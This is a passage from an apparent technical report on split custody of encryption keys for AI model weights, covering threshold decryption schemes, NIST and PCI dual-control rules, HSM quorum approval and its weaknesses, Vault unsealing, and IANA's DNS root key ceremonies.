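3. Each holder adds up the points from the remaining dealers. The sum is that holder's share.

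Here is how three holders could have created the example key. Points are modulo 11 and public values modulo 23:

| Dealer | Polynomial | Point for holder 1 | Point for holder 2 | Point for holder 3 | Public value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1 | 4 + x | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2⁴ = 16 |
| Holder 2 | 9 + 5x | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2⁹ = 6 |
| Holder 3 | 5 + 8x | 2 | 10 | 7 | 2⁵ = 9 |
| Combined | 7 + 3x | 10 | 2 | 5 | 16 × 6 × 9 = 13 |

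The bottom row has the same shares and public key as before, but no holder alone can work out that s is 7.

Gennaro et al. (2007) showed in *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* that a few dishonest participants can bias the key that Pedersen's protocol produces. Suppose holder 3 wants the public key to be an even number. Once the others have published 16 and 6, he can calculate that the public key will be 13 with his contribution and 16 × 6 = 4 without it. He deliberately sends someone a bad point and waits for the complaint. If he wants the key that includes his contribution, he answers with the correct point. Otherwise he stays silent, and the group disqualifies him. With a large group of numbers, choosing between two random candidates raises his chance of an even key from one half to about three quarters.

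This doesn't reveal s to him, and no known theft has depended on it. But security proofs generally assume that the key is uniformly random, so they no longer apply. Gennaro and colleagues found that Pedersen's protocol is still good enough for some uses, including a threshold version of Schnorr signatures. That result doesn't automatically extend to threshold ElGamal, whose proof relies on a different assumption.

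In their repair, the holders first share their secrets under Pedersen's perfectly hiding commitments, so nobody can calculate a candidate public key while the group decides whom to disqualify. Each remaining holder publishes g raised to their secret only after that decision. If one refuses, the others reconstruct that secret from their points and include it anyway, so dropping out no longer changes the key. The repair needs an extra round of messages and enough honest holders to meet the threshold.

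A developer who creates a wrapping key once every few years has little reason to save one round of communication among five people, though the extra round might matter to a service that creates keys constantly. Newer protocols also need few rounds. *Adaptively Secure, Universally Composable Distributed Generation of Discrete-Logarithm Based Keys* describes one that withstands adaptive attackers and finishes in three rounds if most participants are honest.

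### Sharing a symmetric key instead

Holders can also share a symmetric key. The most direct way to use it without reassembling it is to run AES, the standard symmetric cipher, as a multi-party computation, in which the holders jointly compute a result without revealing their inputs. The output would be ordinary AES ciphertext, but Agrawal, Dai and colleagues (2022) note that the holders would have to exchange a great deal of data. Schemes designed for shared keys are much faster.

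The best known scheme is DiSE, first published in 2018. It uses a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. To wrap D, a machine commits to it and sends the commitment to enough holders. Each returns a partial value, and the values combine into a mask for D. To unwrap D, the machine sends the same commitment, gets the same mask, and checks that the recovered key matches the commitment.

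One way to build the shared function resembles the padlocks in Shamir's puzzle. For a three-of-five scheme, the holders create ten ordinary secret keys, one for each possible pair of holders, and give each key to the three holders outside that pair. Each key defines a function, and the mask is the XOR of all ten outputs. Any three holders have all ten keys between them, while any two lack exactly one. No dealer is needed, because one of the three holders of each key can generate it for the other two. The number of keys grows quickly, though, and 18 holders with a threshold of ten would need 48,620.

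In *DiSE*, Agrawal, Mohassel and colleagues (2019) reported up to one million encryptions or decryptions a second, or alternatively a latency under one millisecond with up to 18 participants. In *DiAE*, Duc, Müller and Vizár (2022) showed that every concrete version of DiSE failed to meet its own strongest definition of security, as did several follow-up designs. They gave simple fixes and measured similar performance for the corrected versions, so a developer should use one of those.

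DiSE has no public key, so the training cluster must contact the holders to save a checkpoint as well as to load one. Christodorescu, Gaddam and colleagues (2021), in *Amortized Threshold Symmetric-key Encryption*, tried to reduce this burden for large datasets, where every record might need its own request. In tests of a successor called HiSE, Dey and Mukherjee (2025) reached more than 6,000 decryptions and up to 3,000 encryptions a second, while adding about 500 bytes to each record. These speeds matter for databases with millions of records, but a developer who saves a checkpoint every hour needs only one wrapping operation an hour. Even if 1,000 machines each requested a data key at once, they would wait less than a second at HiSE's rate. Whether automated devices or people hold the shares matters far more, since three executives could not approve a request every hour, day and night.

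Jarecki, Krawczyk and Resch proposed a different approach in 2019, based on a threshold oblivious pseudorandom function. The machine derives D from the checkpoint's name and the holders' shared key, and the holders never see the name. In the modulo-23 example, suppose the name hashes to 8. The machine disguises the 8 by raising it to a random power, say 5, and sends the result, 16, to the holders. They respond as before, and the machine combines their answers into 18. It then removes the disguise by raising 18 to the power 9, which works because 5 × 9 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. The result is 12, which equals 8⁷, and its hash serves as D.

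This keeps a storage provider from learning which files its customers open. In split custody, this secrecy is a drawback, because holders cannot refuse a request for the wrong checkpoint if they cannot see which checkpoint it concerns. Laud and colleagues also disguise the ciphertext from the server, which suits the phone credentials they had in mind better than model weights.

### What a quantum computer would break

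A thief who copies the encrypted checkpoint today can keep it until better computers exist. The checkpoint should remain safe, because the best known general quantum attack would still need roughly 2¹²⁸ steps to find a 256-bit AES key. An elliptic-curve private key would be much easier to find, since a large enough quantum computer could solve discrete logarithms efficiently.

The thief would therefore attack the wrapped data key. In the example, he would compute s = 7 from the public key 13, raise the stored c to that power, and recover D. He would not need any holder's help, whatever the threshold, because the public key mathematically determines the private one. Once he had computed s, he could open every checkpoint wrapped under that key. A developer cannot count on keeping h secret, because every machine that wraps data keys needs it. If h did stay secret, that would obstruct the thief,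 since he could find r but not hʳ.

The ten-key version of DiSE avoids the problem because it uses only symmetric functions. Versions based on discrete logarithms still have it, as does the oblivious scheme above, where anyone who recorded a single request and its combined answer could compute the shared key. *EQuADiSE* (Sinha, Patranabis and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) describes a quantum-safe relative of DiSE based on lattices, the mathematical structures behind most post-quantum encryption.

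How much this matters depends on how long the weights need protection. A model that competitors have overtaken may be worth little by the time such a computer exists, but one that can help design weapons could still be dangerous. Regulated organisations also have a deadline, because NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable public-key encryption standards by 2035. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) notes this plan and adds that hybrids, which combine an old scheme with a post-quantum one and stay secure if either does, could remain in use.

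A hybrid seems the most practical choice for now. The cluster can split D into two random-looking values whose XOR is D, wrap one with threshold ElGamal, and wrap the other under a post-quantum key in an HSM. A thief with a quantum computer and the stored files would still lack the value wrapped under the HSM's key, and an insider who controlled the HSM would still need the holders to decrypt the other value.

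### Post-quantum threshold decryption and NIST's call

Replacing ElGamal with a post-quantum scheme is not straightforward. ML-KEM, NIST's main post-quantum standard for delivering keys, uses small random errors to hide a message. Applying the private key recovers the message with some errors left in it, and rounding removes them. If the holders published their partial results before rounding, the leftover errors could leak information about their shares. The holders can mask this information by adding much larger errors, which generally requires larger ciphertexts, or they can do the rounding as a multi-party computation.

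ML-KEM also checks a ciphertext by decrypting it, encrypting the result again and comparing the new ciphertext with the original. Shoup and Gennaro warned against this order of decrypting before checking. To keep the intermediate result hidden, the holders would have to perform the whole check jointly, including its hashing. *Adding Distributed Decryption and Key Generation to a Ring-LWE Based CCA Encryption* (Kraitsberg, Lindell and colleagues, 2018) does this for a related lattice scheme and reports the first timings for the SHA-3 hash function in a multi-party computation.

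NIST is now collecting designs for threshold schemes. Brandão and Peralta's call, published in January 2026, covers threshold versions of NIST's algorithms, including RSA, AES and ML-KEM, as well as schemes that NIST has not standardised. Each team must first present a preview, then submit a full specification, open-source code, performance measurements and notes on patents. The threshold schemes need a proof of security against holders who actively cheat, and an argument that they withstand adaptive attackers.

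The previews began with a workshop on 26–29 January 2026, for which *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (2026) announced more than 40 talks. After three rounds, NIST lists 60 preview write-ups. Forty of them cover signatures, and only seven cover public-key encryption or decryption. Five of those seven name a system with a bearing on post-quantum decryption:

| Entry | Approach |
|---|---|
| Amber | Lattice-based key encapsulation |
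| Kea | Encryption from isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves |
| Adamas | Lattice-based decryption |
| THQC | Decryption for HQC, a code-based scheme that NIST is standardising |
| Holocron | Public-key encryption through fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data |

Only THQC and Holocron are in the category for NIST's own public-key encryption algorithms. The Amber and Holocron teams reported patents or pending patents that might apply.

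The previews describe only plans, and most of these designs have had little outside scrutiny. NIST originally set a deadline of 19 October 2026 for full submissions, but later decided to confirm the dates only after the third round of talks. The call is meant to produce reference material and an initial report, expected around 2027, but will not directly produce a standard. A developer who needs post-quantum protection sooner will have to use a hybrid, a symmetric threshold scheme, or an HSM with quorum approval.

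### The data key on the requesting machine

All these schemes still deliver the complete D to the machine that requested it, where an intruder can copy it as soon as the partial results are combined.

In principle, the holders could decrypt the weights themselves and never release D. A two-terabyte checkpoint contains 125 billion 16-byte AES blocks. Even at a million blocks a second, DiSE's best rate for its much simpler operation, loading the model once would take about 35 hours. The machine would still end up with the plaintext weights.

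Hiding D would help in one respect. A cap on outgoing data could delay theft of the weights by weeks, but D is only 32 bytes and would get out almost instantly. A thief who had already copied the encrypted checkpoint from a less protected storage system would then need only D to decrypt it.

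## Dual control and split knowledge: what standards require and how hardware enforces it

Banks and governments divided control of keys long before threshold decryption existed. Their rules require split knowledge, meaning that no one person knows enough to reconstruct the key, and dual control, meaning that no one person can use it alone. A system can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

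Suppose a developer prints the key K on a sheet of paper, locks it in a safe with two combination locks, and gives each of two officers one combination. Neither officer can open the safe alone, so this is dual control. But when they open it together, either can photograph the sheet and use K alone from then on.

Now suppose that each officer types a random number into an HSM, which combines the two numbers into K. Neither officer knows K, so this is split knowledge. But if the HSM then unwraps data keys for any program that logs in with the right password, an administrator who has that password can decrypt every checkpoint alone. A developer could easily create this weakness even after a careful key ceremony, because the officers only take part in loading K, and an ordinary service account uses it afterwards.

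### NIST's rules for keys in shares

The main US guidance is NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management*, whose fifth revision came out in May 2020. Splitting a key is optional under this guidance, but if an organisation does so, the key may exist outside a cryptographic module (the hardware or software that performs the encryption) only as shares. Anyone with too few shares to reconstruct the key must learn nothing about it from them except possibly its length. The organisation must generate the key and its shares in a module validated under the federal standard FIPS 140, or get them from a source that the US government has approved for national security information.

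NIST does not accept a 128-bit key made by joining two 64-bit halves. Joining halves has the same weakness as cutting K into strips. The usual alternative is to combine full-length components by XOR. To split the 8-bit key 10110010 in two, the module draws 01101100 at random as one component and computes 11011110 as the other. Each component alone is consistent with every possible key. This method is simpler than Shamir's but less tolerant of loss, because losing either component means losing the key.

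NIST's rule prevents a developer from rebuilding K in an ordinary program but may still allow it on an ordinary computer. The draft sixth revision of *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) explains that a module at the lowest FIPS 140 level can be software on a general-purpose machine and often relies on that machine for protection. A developer could therefore follow the rule by rebuilding K with validated software on a laptop, even if the laptop's administrator could copy K from memory.

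The two revisions define split knowledge differently. In revision 5, holders can combine their shares into a key or use each share to "perform independent cryptographic operations", which describes threshold decryption well. The draft defines a split-knowledge procedure only as a way to establish a key by combining shares. If NIST keeps that wording, developers who use threshold decryption may no longer be able to cite the definition to support their design.

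To protect a secret key that people transport by hand, the draft lets the sender encrypt it, use a trusted courier or similar physical protection, or split it so that no individual can get all the shares. That last condition is too weak for a threshold scheme, because someone with three shares of a three-of-five key can rebuild it without having all five.

NIST took comments on the draft until 5 February 2026. Revision 5 still appears to be the current version, and the security firm Encryption Consulting's *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?* describes revision 6 as not yet final.

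### What a certified HSM guarantees

FIPS 140-3, the current version of the federal standard, takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. It has four levels. According to Barker and Barker's summary, Level 3 requires secret keys to enter or leave the module encrypted, over a trusted channel, or through split-knowledge procedures. A trusted channel is a protected link that can carry plaintext keys and key components to the module.

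Level 3 also requires the module to identify each operator individually, whereas Level 2 requires it only to verify the operator's role. This matters for a quorum because a module that checks only for the "officer" role cannot distinguish two officers from one officer who logs in twice.

These rules cover how a key enters or leaves the device and how operators log in. A Level 3 HSM can meet them and still let one authorised operator unwrap data keys alone. A developer who buys a certified HSM therefore still has to check that it supports quorum approval and enable that feature for the right operations.

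### Payment cards and two-person integrity

Companies that handle payment-card data follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, now in version 4.0.1. WithPCI, an unofficial site, reproduces one of its requirements in *3.7.6 Split knowledge and dual control for manual key management operations*. Requirement 3.7.6 demands both split knowledge and dual control, but only for "manual cleartext" operations, in which staff handle unencrypted keys themselves. Such a rule would cover the printed copy of K in the safe, but not an HSM that generates K internally and unwraps data keys automatically.

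The same standard lets a company store a whole key in an HSM, encrypt it under another key that is at least as strong and stored elsewhere, or split it into full-length components or shares. Because splitting is optional, a company can comply even if one administrator's account can decrypt everything.

The scope of requirement 3.7.6 seems to have narrowed between versions 4.0 and 4.0.1. In a copy of version 4.0 on the compliance site Securitm, the requirement applies to manual operations and also where the encryption product does not control key management. WithPCI reproduces a shorter note for version 4.0.1, which mentions only manual operations.

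A related standard, PCI PIN, protects the PINs that cardholders type into machines. Securitm's copy, *PIN Security Requirements*, limits how many shares of a key one person may see, even at different times. If any two of the shares A, B and C can rebuild a key, someone who has given up A must never receive B or C, because they may have kept a record of A. This complicates the advice, reproduced in Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard, to rotate the people who exercise dual authorisation. Rotating approvers is harmless, but moving old shares among staff gradually gives more people enough shares to rebuild the key.

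The PIN rules are less strict when the threshold is higher. If a key needs three of five shares, one custodian may hold two, as long as someone else must supply the third. That preserves dual control, but a thief then has to recruit only two people instead of three. A developer who wants to require three people should state that requirement separately from the number of shares.

US rules for communications-security keys include a version of dual control called two-person integrity, which applies to top-secret key material. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to the material, and each must know the procedure well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The key itself may be whole, so the protection depends on both people watching each other attentively.

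None of these rules, by its own terms, obliges an AI developer to split control of the key to its weights:

| Rule | What it covers | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST key-management guidance | Any key that an organisation chooses to split | US federal agencies, for unclassified systems; voluntary for others |
| FIPS 140-3, Level 3 | Secret keys entering or leaving a module | Makers of modules certified at that level |
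| PCI DSS 3.7.6 | Unencrypted keys that staff handle manually | Organisations that protect stored card data |
| PCI PIN | Keys that protect cardholders' PINs | Organisations that process PINs |
| US two-person integrity | Physical access to top-secret key material | Government bodies and contractors that hold it |

A contract could still make some of them binding, for example if a developer stored a model on a government system. An AI company that sells subscriptions by card is also a merchant under the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Glossary of Terms, Abbreviations, and Acronyms* (2022), which defines a merchant as anyone who accepts the participating card brands. But the company's duties under requirement 3.7.6 cover only the keys to its customers' card data, not those to its models.

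### How an HSM counts approvals

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out HSMs under the name CloudHSM and calls its version of quorum approval "M of N". It works as follows:

1. **Enrolment.** Each approver creates a key pair for digital signatures. In AWS's *Using quorum authentication for crypto officers*, which covers an older command-line tool, the approver signs a small file of up to 245 bytes and submits it with the signature and a 2,048-bit RSA public key. The valid signature shows that the approver has the matching private key. The HSM records the public key under that person's account.
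2. **Threshold.** An administrator sets the minimum number of approvals for a type of operation, such as managing users.
3. **Request.** Someone who wants to perform the operation asks the HSM for a token, a piece of data that the approvers will sign. The request specifies the type of operation.
4. **Approval.** Each approver signs the token with their private key, which never has to leave their own device.
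5. **Use.** The requester returns the token with the signatures. The HSM checks them against the enrolled public keys, counts the valid ones and allows the operation if there are enough. The token expires after a limited time, so nobody can collect approvals now and use them next year.

If someone tries to create a user without enough signatures, AWS shows the HSM rejecting the command with an authentication error. The approvers hold only keys for signing their approvals and no shares of K.

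The wording of a token determines what the approvers have agreed to. In AWS's older tool, the requester obtains a token for a numbered service, such as 3 for user management. An approver who signs it approves a type of operation and may have to trust a colleague about which user will be added. For a model, approval of "key usage" in general would be much too broad. The signed request should name the checkpoint, the purpose and the machine that will receive D. The labels in Shoup and Gennaro's threshold scheme can include these details.

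The threshold also needs protection. If adding a user takes three approvals but changing that threshold takes only two, two dishonest officers could lower it to two and then add whomever they liked. According to AWS's *Change the quorum minimum value for crypto officers*, service 4 governs changes to service 3's threshold, and administrators must set service 4's threshold at least as high as service 3's.

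Approvers' signing keys also become targets. AWS uses the same key for quorum approval and the second factor at login, so a thief who obtains an approver's password and key file can log in and approve. If three approvers keep their key files on company laptops, the person who administers those laptops may be able to copy all three and meet the threshold alone. Keeping each private key in a hardware token prevents copying, but malware on the laptop could still show the approver one request and send another to the token for signature, unless the token has its own screen.

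### Approval services in the cloud

Cloud providers also offer approval systems that don't require the customer to run an HSM. AWS introduced a multi-party approval service in 2025, initially to control access to protected backups. The customer names a team of approvers and sets how many of them must agree. When someone requests a protected operation, the service notifies the team and allows it if enough members agree in time.

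Such a service can protect only the operations the provider has connected to it. A developer should check whether those operations include decryption under K, or only rarer actions such as restoring a backup. The approvers also log in through an identity system, and an administrator who can reset their passwords and register new phones for them could log in as each approver and approve a request alone.

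Approval by the developer's staff still does little to restrain the provider. Barker and Barker recommend choosing an HSM that supports several ways of keeping control of keys in the cloud. One of them, double key encryption, divides control between the customer and the provider. The customer encrypts the keying material in its own HSM and the provider encrypts the result again. For a data key D, the stored item would be:

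Enc(provider's key, Enc(K, D))

The provider must remove the outer layer and the developer's HSM the inner one, so neither can recover D from storage without the other. This two-of-two arrangement uses only ordinary encryption, but it has no spare key holder, so the developer loses access to the checkpoint if either key is lost.

### Vault: three people to start it, one to use it

HashiCorp Vault is a widely used server program that stores passwords and keys and can encrypt data for other programs, so a developer could use it to wrap data keys. Vault encrypts everything it stores with an encryption key, encrypts that key with a root key, and encrypts the root key with an unseal key. By default it splits the unseal key into five Shamir shares, any three of which can rebuild it.

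When Vault starts, it is "sealed" and can't read its storage. Three holders enter their shares, usually from their own computers, and Vault rebuilds the unseal key and decrypts the root key. It then keeps what it needs in memory until someone seals it again or the server restarts, which could be months later. Until then, any program with the right access token can ask Vault to unwrap a data key without notifying the holders. The Shamir shares therefore protect Vault's stored files and backups but don't provide dual control over each checkpoint.

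If the server restarts, even in the middle of the night, every program that depends on Vault stops until three people enter their shares. Many companies therefore use automatic unsealing, in which Vault sends its encrypted root key to a cloud key management service or an HSM to be decrypted. No person takes part, so anyone who controls Vault's credentials for that service and has a copy of Vault's storage could unseal their own copy of Vault.

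Vault still issues shares, called recovery keys, when it unseals automatically. A quorum of holders can use them to authorise certain administrative tasks, such as creating a new access token with full privileges, but not to decrypt the root key. If a developer permanently loses the key in the cloud service, even all five holders together cannot open Vault with their shares. A company that switches from manual to automatic unsealing may keep the same five people and the same threshold but have much less protection against both theft and loss.

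### Ways round a quorum

An attacker can get around an HSM's quorum without forging a signature, because the HSM requires the quorum only for some operations. AWS's *quorum* lists the administrative ones: creating and deleting users, changing passwords, setting thresholds, and turning off quorum or multi-factor authentication. AWS lists key management and key usage as separate services, for accounts that work with keys. If a developer required a quorum only for the administrative operations, a lone administrator couldn't add accounts, but an existing account could still unwrap every data key without approval. The developer also has to look for indirect routes, such as exporting K under another wrapping key the attacker controls.

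A single administrator may also be able to defeat the quorum before it is turned on, by creating five accounts and enrolling a public key of his own for each. The HSM would later count five approvers, although one person held all five private keys. To prevent this, each approver can bring a public key to a witnessed ceremony and check that the device has recorded it.

HSMs in a group can also end up with different settings. AWS's older tool warned administrators that it did not automatically copy some changes to devices where the command had failed. If one of those changes raised the number of approvals required, a device that missed it might still accept fewer, and an attacker would need to find only one such device.

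Backups create a similar problem. NIST permits organisations to back up a wrapping key, and a developer would almost have to, since losing K would make every checkpoint it protects unreadable. According to the training site Tutorials Dojo, AWS automatically makes encrypted CloudHSM backups, keeps them for 90 days, and lets customers restore or clone a cluster in another region. Suppose a developer turns on quorum approval on 1 June, when K is already in the HSM. A backup from 31 May could last until 29 August. If it contains the old users and settings, someone who has permission to restore it and remembers an old password could use K without a quorum. The developer can avoid this by turning on quorum approval before generating K.

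Some manufacturers let HSMs copy keys to each other if the devices share a secret from their initial setup. Anyone who has that secret and the necessary administrator credentials may be able to clone K into a new HSM without a quorum, even if the original HSM enforces a three-person rule. The secret should therefore be protected as well as K is, and many products let it be split among several people. Microsoft similarly protects the recovery data for its Azure Managed HSM. The customer supplies several public keys when activating the HSM, and restoring it elsewhere requires a chosen number of the matching private keys.

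The HSM's built-in software, called firmware, counts the signatures. The device accepts new firmware if it has a valid signature from the manufacturer, so anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could install a version that skips the quorum check or exports K. Requiring several approvals for updates restrains the developer's own administrators, but it may not stop someone who exploits a bug in the update process. It also cannot reveal a backdoor in an update that the approvers believe is genuine.

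An administrator's reset powers can lead to theft or loss, depending on what he resets. A factory reset normally erases the keys, so he could destroy access to the checkpoints but not read them. It is worse if he resets the approvers' passwords and replaces their public keys, because he could then approve his own requests. CloudHSM lets customers require quorum approval for password changes, but a group that has lost too many of its signing keys may then be unable to enrol replacements.

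### Compared with a key in shares

In threshold decryption, an administrator cannot make one share sufficient by changing a setting. A thief who restores a backup of one holder's device or installs malicious firmware on it gets only one share and still needs t − 1 others. This advantage disappears if all the shares are in the same model of HSM or the same cloud account.

An HSM can enforce rules that depend on circumstances, such as rejecting expired approvals or requiring a lawyer as well as two engineers, which the mathematics of secret sharing cannot. It can also identify each approver in its log, whereas three holders who meet privately to combine Shamir shares need not leave any record. When an approver leaves, administrators delete the account and that person's signature no longer counts. With secret sharing, a former holder who kept a copy of a share can still use it until the other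 holders replace theirs.

The two methods can be combined. A developer could create the private wrapping key as three shares, any two of which can decrypt, and put each share in an HSM from a different manufacturer. Each HSM could require approval from two people before returning a partial result. If each device had separate approvers, a theft through the normal procedure would take four people. A thief who bypassed one HSM's quorum would still need a partial result from a second HSM with different firmware, backups and administrators. However, every legitimate request would also need four people, which may be acceptable for opening an archived model but hardly for restarting a server.

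## Key ceremonies for the DNS root and certificate authorities

A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed and recorded procedure for generating or using an important key. The operators of the DNS root use their most important key at ceremonies about four times a year. In addition to an HSM quorum, they rely on safes, witnesses and separate groups of staff, so using the key takes at least seven people. They can accept this requirement because they use the key so rarely. Certificate authorities also hold ceremonies for their most important keys.

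### What the root key signs

The DNS translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. It originally had no strong protection against forged answers, so engineers added digital signatures through a set of extensions called DNSSEC. Programs called resolvers look up names for users, and a resolver that checks signatures follows a chain:

1. It starts with a stored copy of the public half of the root's key signing key (KSK).
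2. With that, it checks the signature on a short list of public keys, which includes the root's zone signing key (ZSK).
3. With the ZSK, it checks the contents of the root zone, including a fingerprint of the key for .org.
4. With the .org key, it checks the fingerprint of the key for example.org, and so on down.

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, controls the KSK through its IANA functions. Verisign, an American company, controls the ZSK. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) bars anyone who helps control one of these keys from helping control the other. At the ceremony, IANA uses the KSK only to approve Verisign's public keys for the coming quarter, so Verisign can sign each new version of the root zone without a ceremony.

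### A ceremony in El Segundo

IANA has two facilities, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, and each has everything needed to use the KSK. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) documents a ceremony in El Segundo on 12 August 2026, which IANA scheduled to last four hours. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes the equipment. A ceremony runs roughly like this:

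1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together. Neither can enter alone.
2. Two safe controllers open the safes that contain the HSMs, a laptop and a set of safe deposit boxes.
3. At least three of seven "crypto officers" unlock their deposit boxes with metal keys they have brought from home. Each takes out a smart card in a tamper-evident bag.
4. The administrator starts the laptop from a DVD that nobody can overwrite and connects it to an HSM.
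5. The officers insert their cards into the HSM one at a time, which activates the KSK.
6. The administrator loads Verisign's request and checks that it is authentic. The HSM signs the public keys in it, and IANA sends the signatures back to Verisign.
7. The staff deactivate the HSM, seal the equipment in new bags and return it to the safes.

The participants follow a script line by line, and the witnesses initial the steps and note the time. Afterwards IANA publishes the annotated script, the footage from three audit cameras, the logs from the laptop and the HSM, and a copy of the laptop's operating system with a fingerprint for checking it. Anyone can watch the ceremony live.

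The crypto officers come from the internet community and have no affiliation with ICANN, its subsidiary that runs IANA, or Verisign. They also report back to that community on how the ceremony went, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*. IANA's public *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN on every smart card to 11223344, so the officers know no secret. The cards stay in the facility between ceremonies, so an officer would have to get past the staff to misuse one. The staff, in turn, need the officers' metal keys to open the boxes without leaving damage. The policy also requires enough officers to stay in the room while the HSM is active.

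### Two thresholds, and the odds of collusion

This is quorum approval, because the whole KSK is inside the HSM. IANA's backup more closely resembles a split wrapping key for model weights. Each facility stores encrypted copies of the KSK, and IANA has split the key that encrypts those copies among seven outsiders called recovery key share holders, who keep their shares in tamper-evident bags in different parts of the world.

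| Task | Outsiders needed | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Use the KSK | 3 of 7 crypto officers | Administrator, witness, two safe controllers |
| Restore the KSK from backup when no working HSM has the key that encrypts it | 5 of 7 share holders | Administrator, witness, one safe controller |

Some of IANA's newer HSMs also allow crypto officers to hold the recovery shares.

A share holder may never have to use a share, so a lost one could go unnoticed for years. IANA therefore requires each holder to prove possession every year. If three of the seven shares were lost, the remaining four would be too few to restore the backup, but IANA could still use the working HSMs to issue new shares. A developer that checks its shares only after its HSMs fail may find too few left to restore its own backup.

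According to IANA, these combinations keep the probability of finding a group willing to collude below one in a million, if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. Most of that protection comes from the staff roles, because the group would also need a dishonest administrator, witness and pair of safe controllers. At the same 5% rate, the chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is about one in 270.

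Multiplying these probabilities assumes that people decide independently. The four staff members work for the same organisation, so a single order from its management to cooperate could remove all the obstacles they present, leaving the officers as the only barrier. An AI developer that filled every role with its own employees would not have even that barrier, which is a good reason to give some shares or approvals to people outside the company.

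### The safe that would not open

The 40th ceremony was due to start in El Segundo on 12 February 2020. The day before, during routine maintenance, IANA's staff found that they could not open one of the safes. Kim Davies, the head of IANA, postponed the ceremony and raised the possibility of moving it to the replica facility in Culpeper in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020). The Register (2020) reported that IANA hired a locksmith, who drilled out the lock. Work began on the Friday morning. Davies's *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (2020) reported that by Saturday afternoon the safe was open and the staff were fitting a new lock. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) puts the start at 5 p.m. that day, a little over three days late.

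Internet users noticed nothing, because the ceremony was for signatures that would take effect in April, more than six weeks later. IANA builds this slack into its schedule. Even in the worst case covered by its practice statement, where staff discover at a ceremony that the KSK is permanently lost, Verisign would have signatures for at least another 33 days.

A developer opening an archived checkpoint for research could probably wait three days for a locksmith, but a company whose inference servers had all restarted could not. It would need either a second site with its own working HSM and enough key holders nearby, or a way to bring the servers back up without opening the safe.

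### The ceremony without its officers

Two months later the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that IANA moved the 41st ceremony from Culpeper to El Segundo, near its Los Angeles staff, and kept attendance to a minimum. Four officers sent their deposit box keys to IANA, and staff used them on the officers' behalf while others watched online.

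This kept the root running, but during the ceremony the employees of one organisation had everything they needed to use the KSK. The three-of-seven rule still applied to the smart cards, but it no longer guaranteed that three independent people were in the room. The officers could have refused to send their keys and could complain publicly about anything they saw on the video, but they could not physically stop the staff. Any scheme that lets holders delegate their shares in an emergency has this weakness, and a thief might try to cause an emergency to exploit it.

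IANA also reduced its need for later ceremonies by signing further ahead at the April 2020 ceremony. It normally produces signatures for one quarter at a time, but on 7 April it revised its policy to allow more when later ceremonies are in doubt. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days, and IANA must hold back the later signatures until the last of them is within 180 days of expiring. IANA and Verisign must both agree to use the exception, and their executives must approve it.

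Signing in advance is a fairly safe way to prepare for a shortage of people, because each signature covers only particular public keys and dates. The equivalent for model weights, unwrapping data keys early and storing them until needed, would be riskier. A data key isn't limited to particular dates, so anyone who stole one could decrypt its checkpoint immediately.

### Replacing the root key

Changing the KSK, called a rollover, is harder than using it because every resolver that checks signatures needs the new public key before IANA starts signing with the new private key. A resolver that lacks the new key after the switch rejects genuine answers, and its users lose access to most of the internet.

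ICANN planned the first rollover for 11 October 2017, seven years after the original key came into use. It postponed the change because signals in the root server system, which ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover Summary and Next Steps* (2018) calls "confusing", raised doubts about whether some resolvers had the new key. After investigation and consultation, it made the switch on 11 October 2018. Four days later, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption, well below the level at which the community had agreed to consider reversing the change.

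The second rollover came eight years after the first, although IANA estimates in its policy that a key will be in use for about five. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover Updates and Observations* (Wessels and Arends) describes how the pandemic delayed the cycle. IANA then generated a replacement key in 2023 but retired it unused because the HSMs that contained it were due for replacement. It generated the current key in 2024. ICANN's *Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) lists what IANA wanted in a new model, including the ability to keep its keys through long periods in a safe without power. That ability would matter equally for an HSM that guards archived checkpoints.

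At the August 2026 ceremony, IANA prepared for the rollover to go wrong. It produced separate sets of signatures for moving to the new key, delaying the move, and backing out of it, so that it could reverse the change without reassembling the officers at short notice. The switch took place on 11 October 2026. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the registry for Japan's .jp domain, ICANN announced four days later that the rollover had gone as planned. ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems were affected. IANA will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

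IANA's handling of a newly generated key would suit a wrapping key well. Staff carry encrypted copies to both facilities before the key enters service. If they lose track of any copy on the way, even briefly, they must treat the key as compromised and never use it. Discarding a key at that stage causes little disruption because nothing depends on it yet. A developer could likewise wait to wrap the first data key until the backups had arrived at the second site and the staff there had restored K from them in a test.

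### Certificate authorities

A certificate authority signs certificates which confirm that a public key belongs to a website. Browsers come with a list of trusted root keys. The authority keeps its root key offline and uses it mainly to sign certificates for intermediate keys, which its servers use to issue certificates to websites. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, issues millions of certificates a day without anyone approving them individually. In 2025 it created two new roots and six new intermediates. It also signed the new roots with its existing ones, so browsers that do not yet list the new roots can still accept certificates issued under them.

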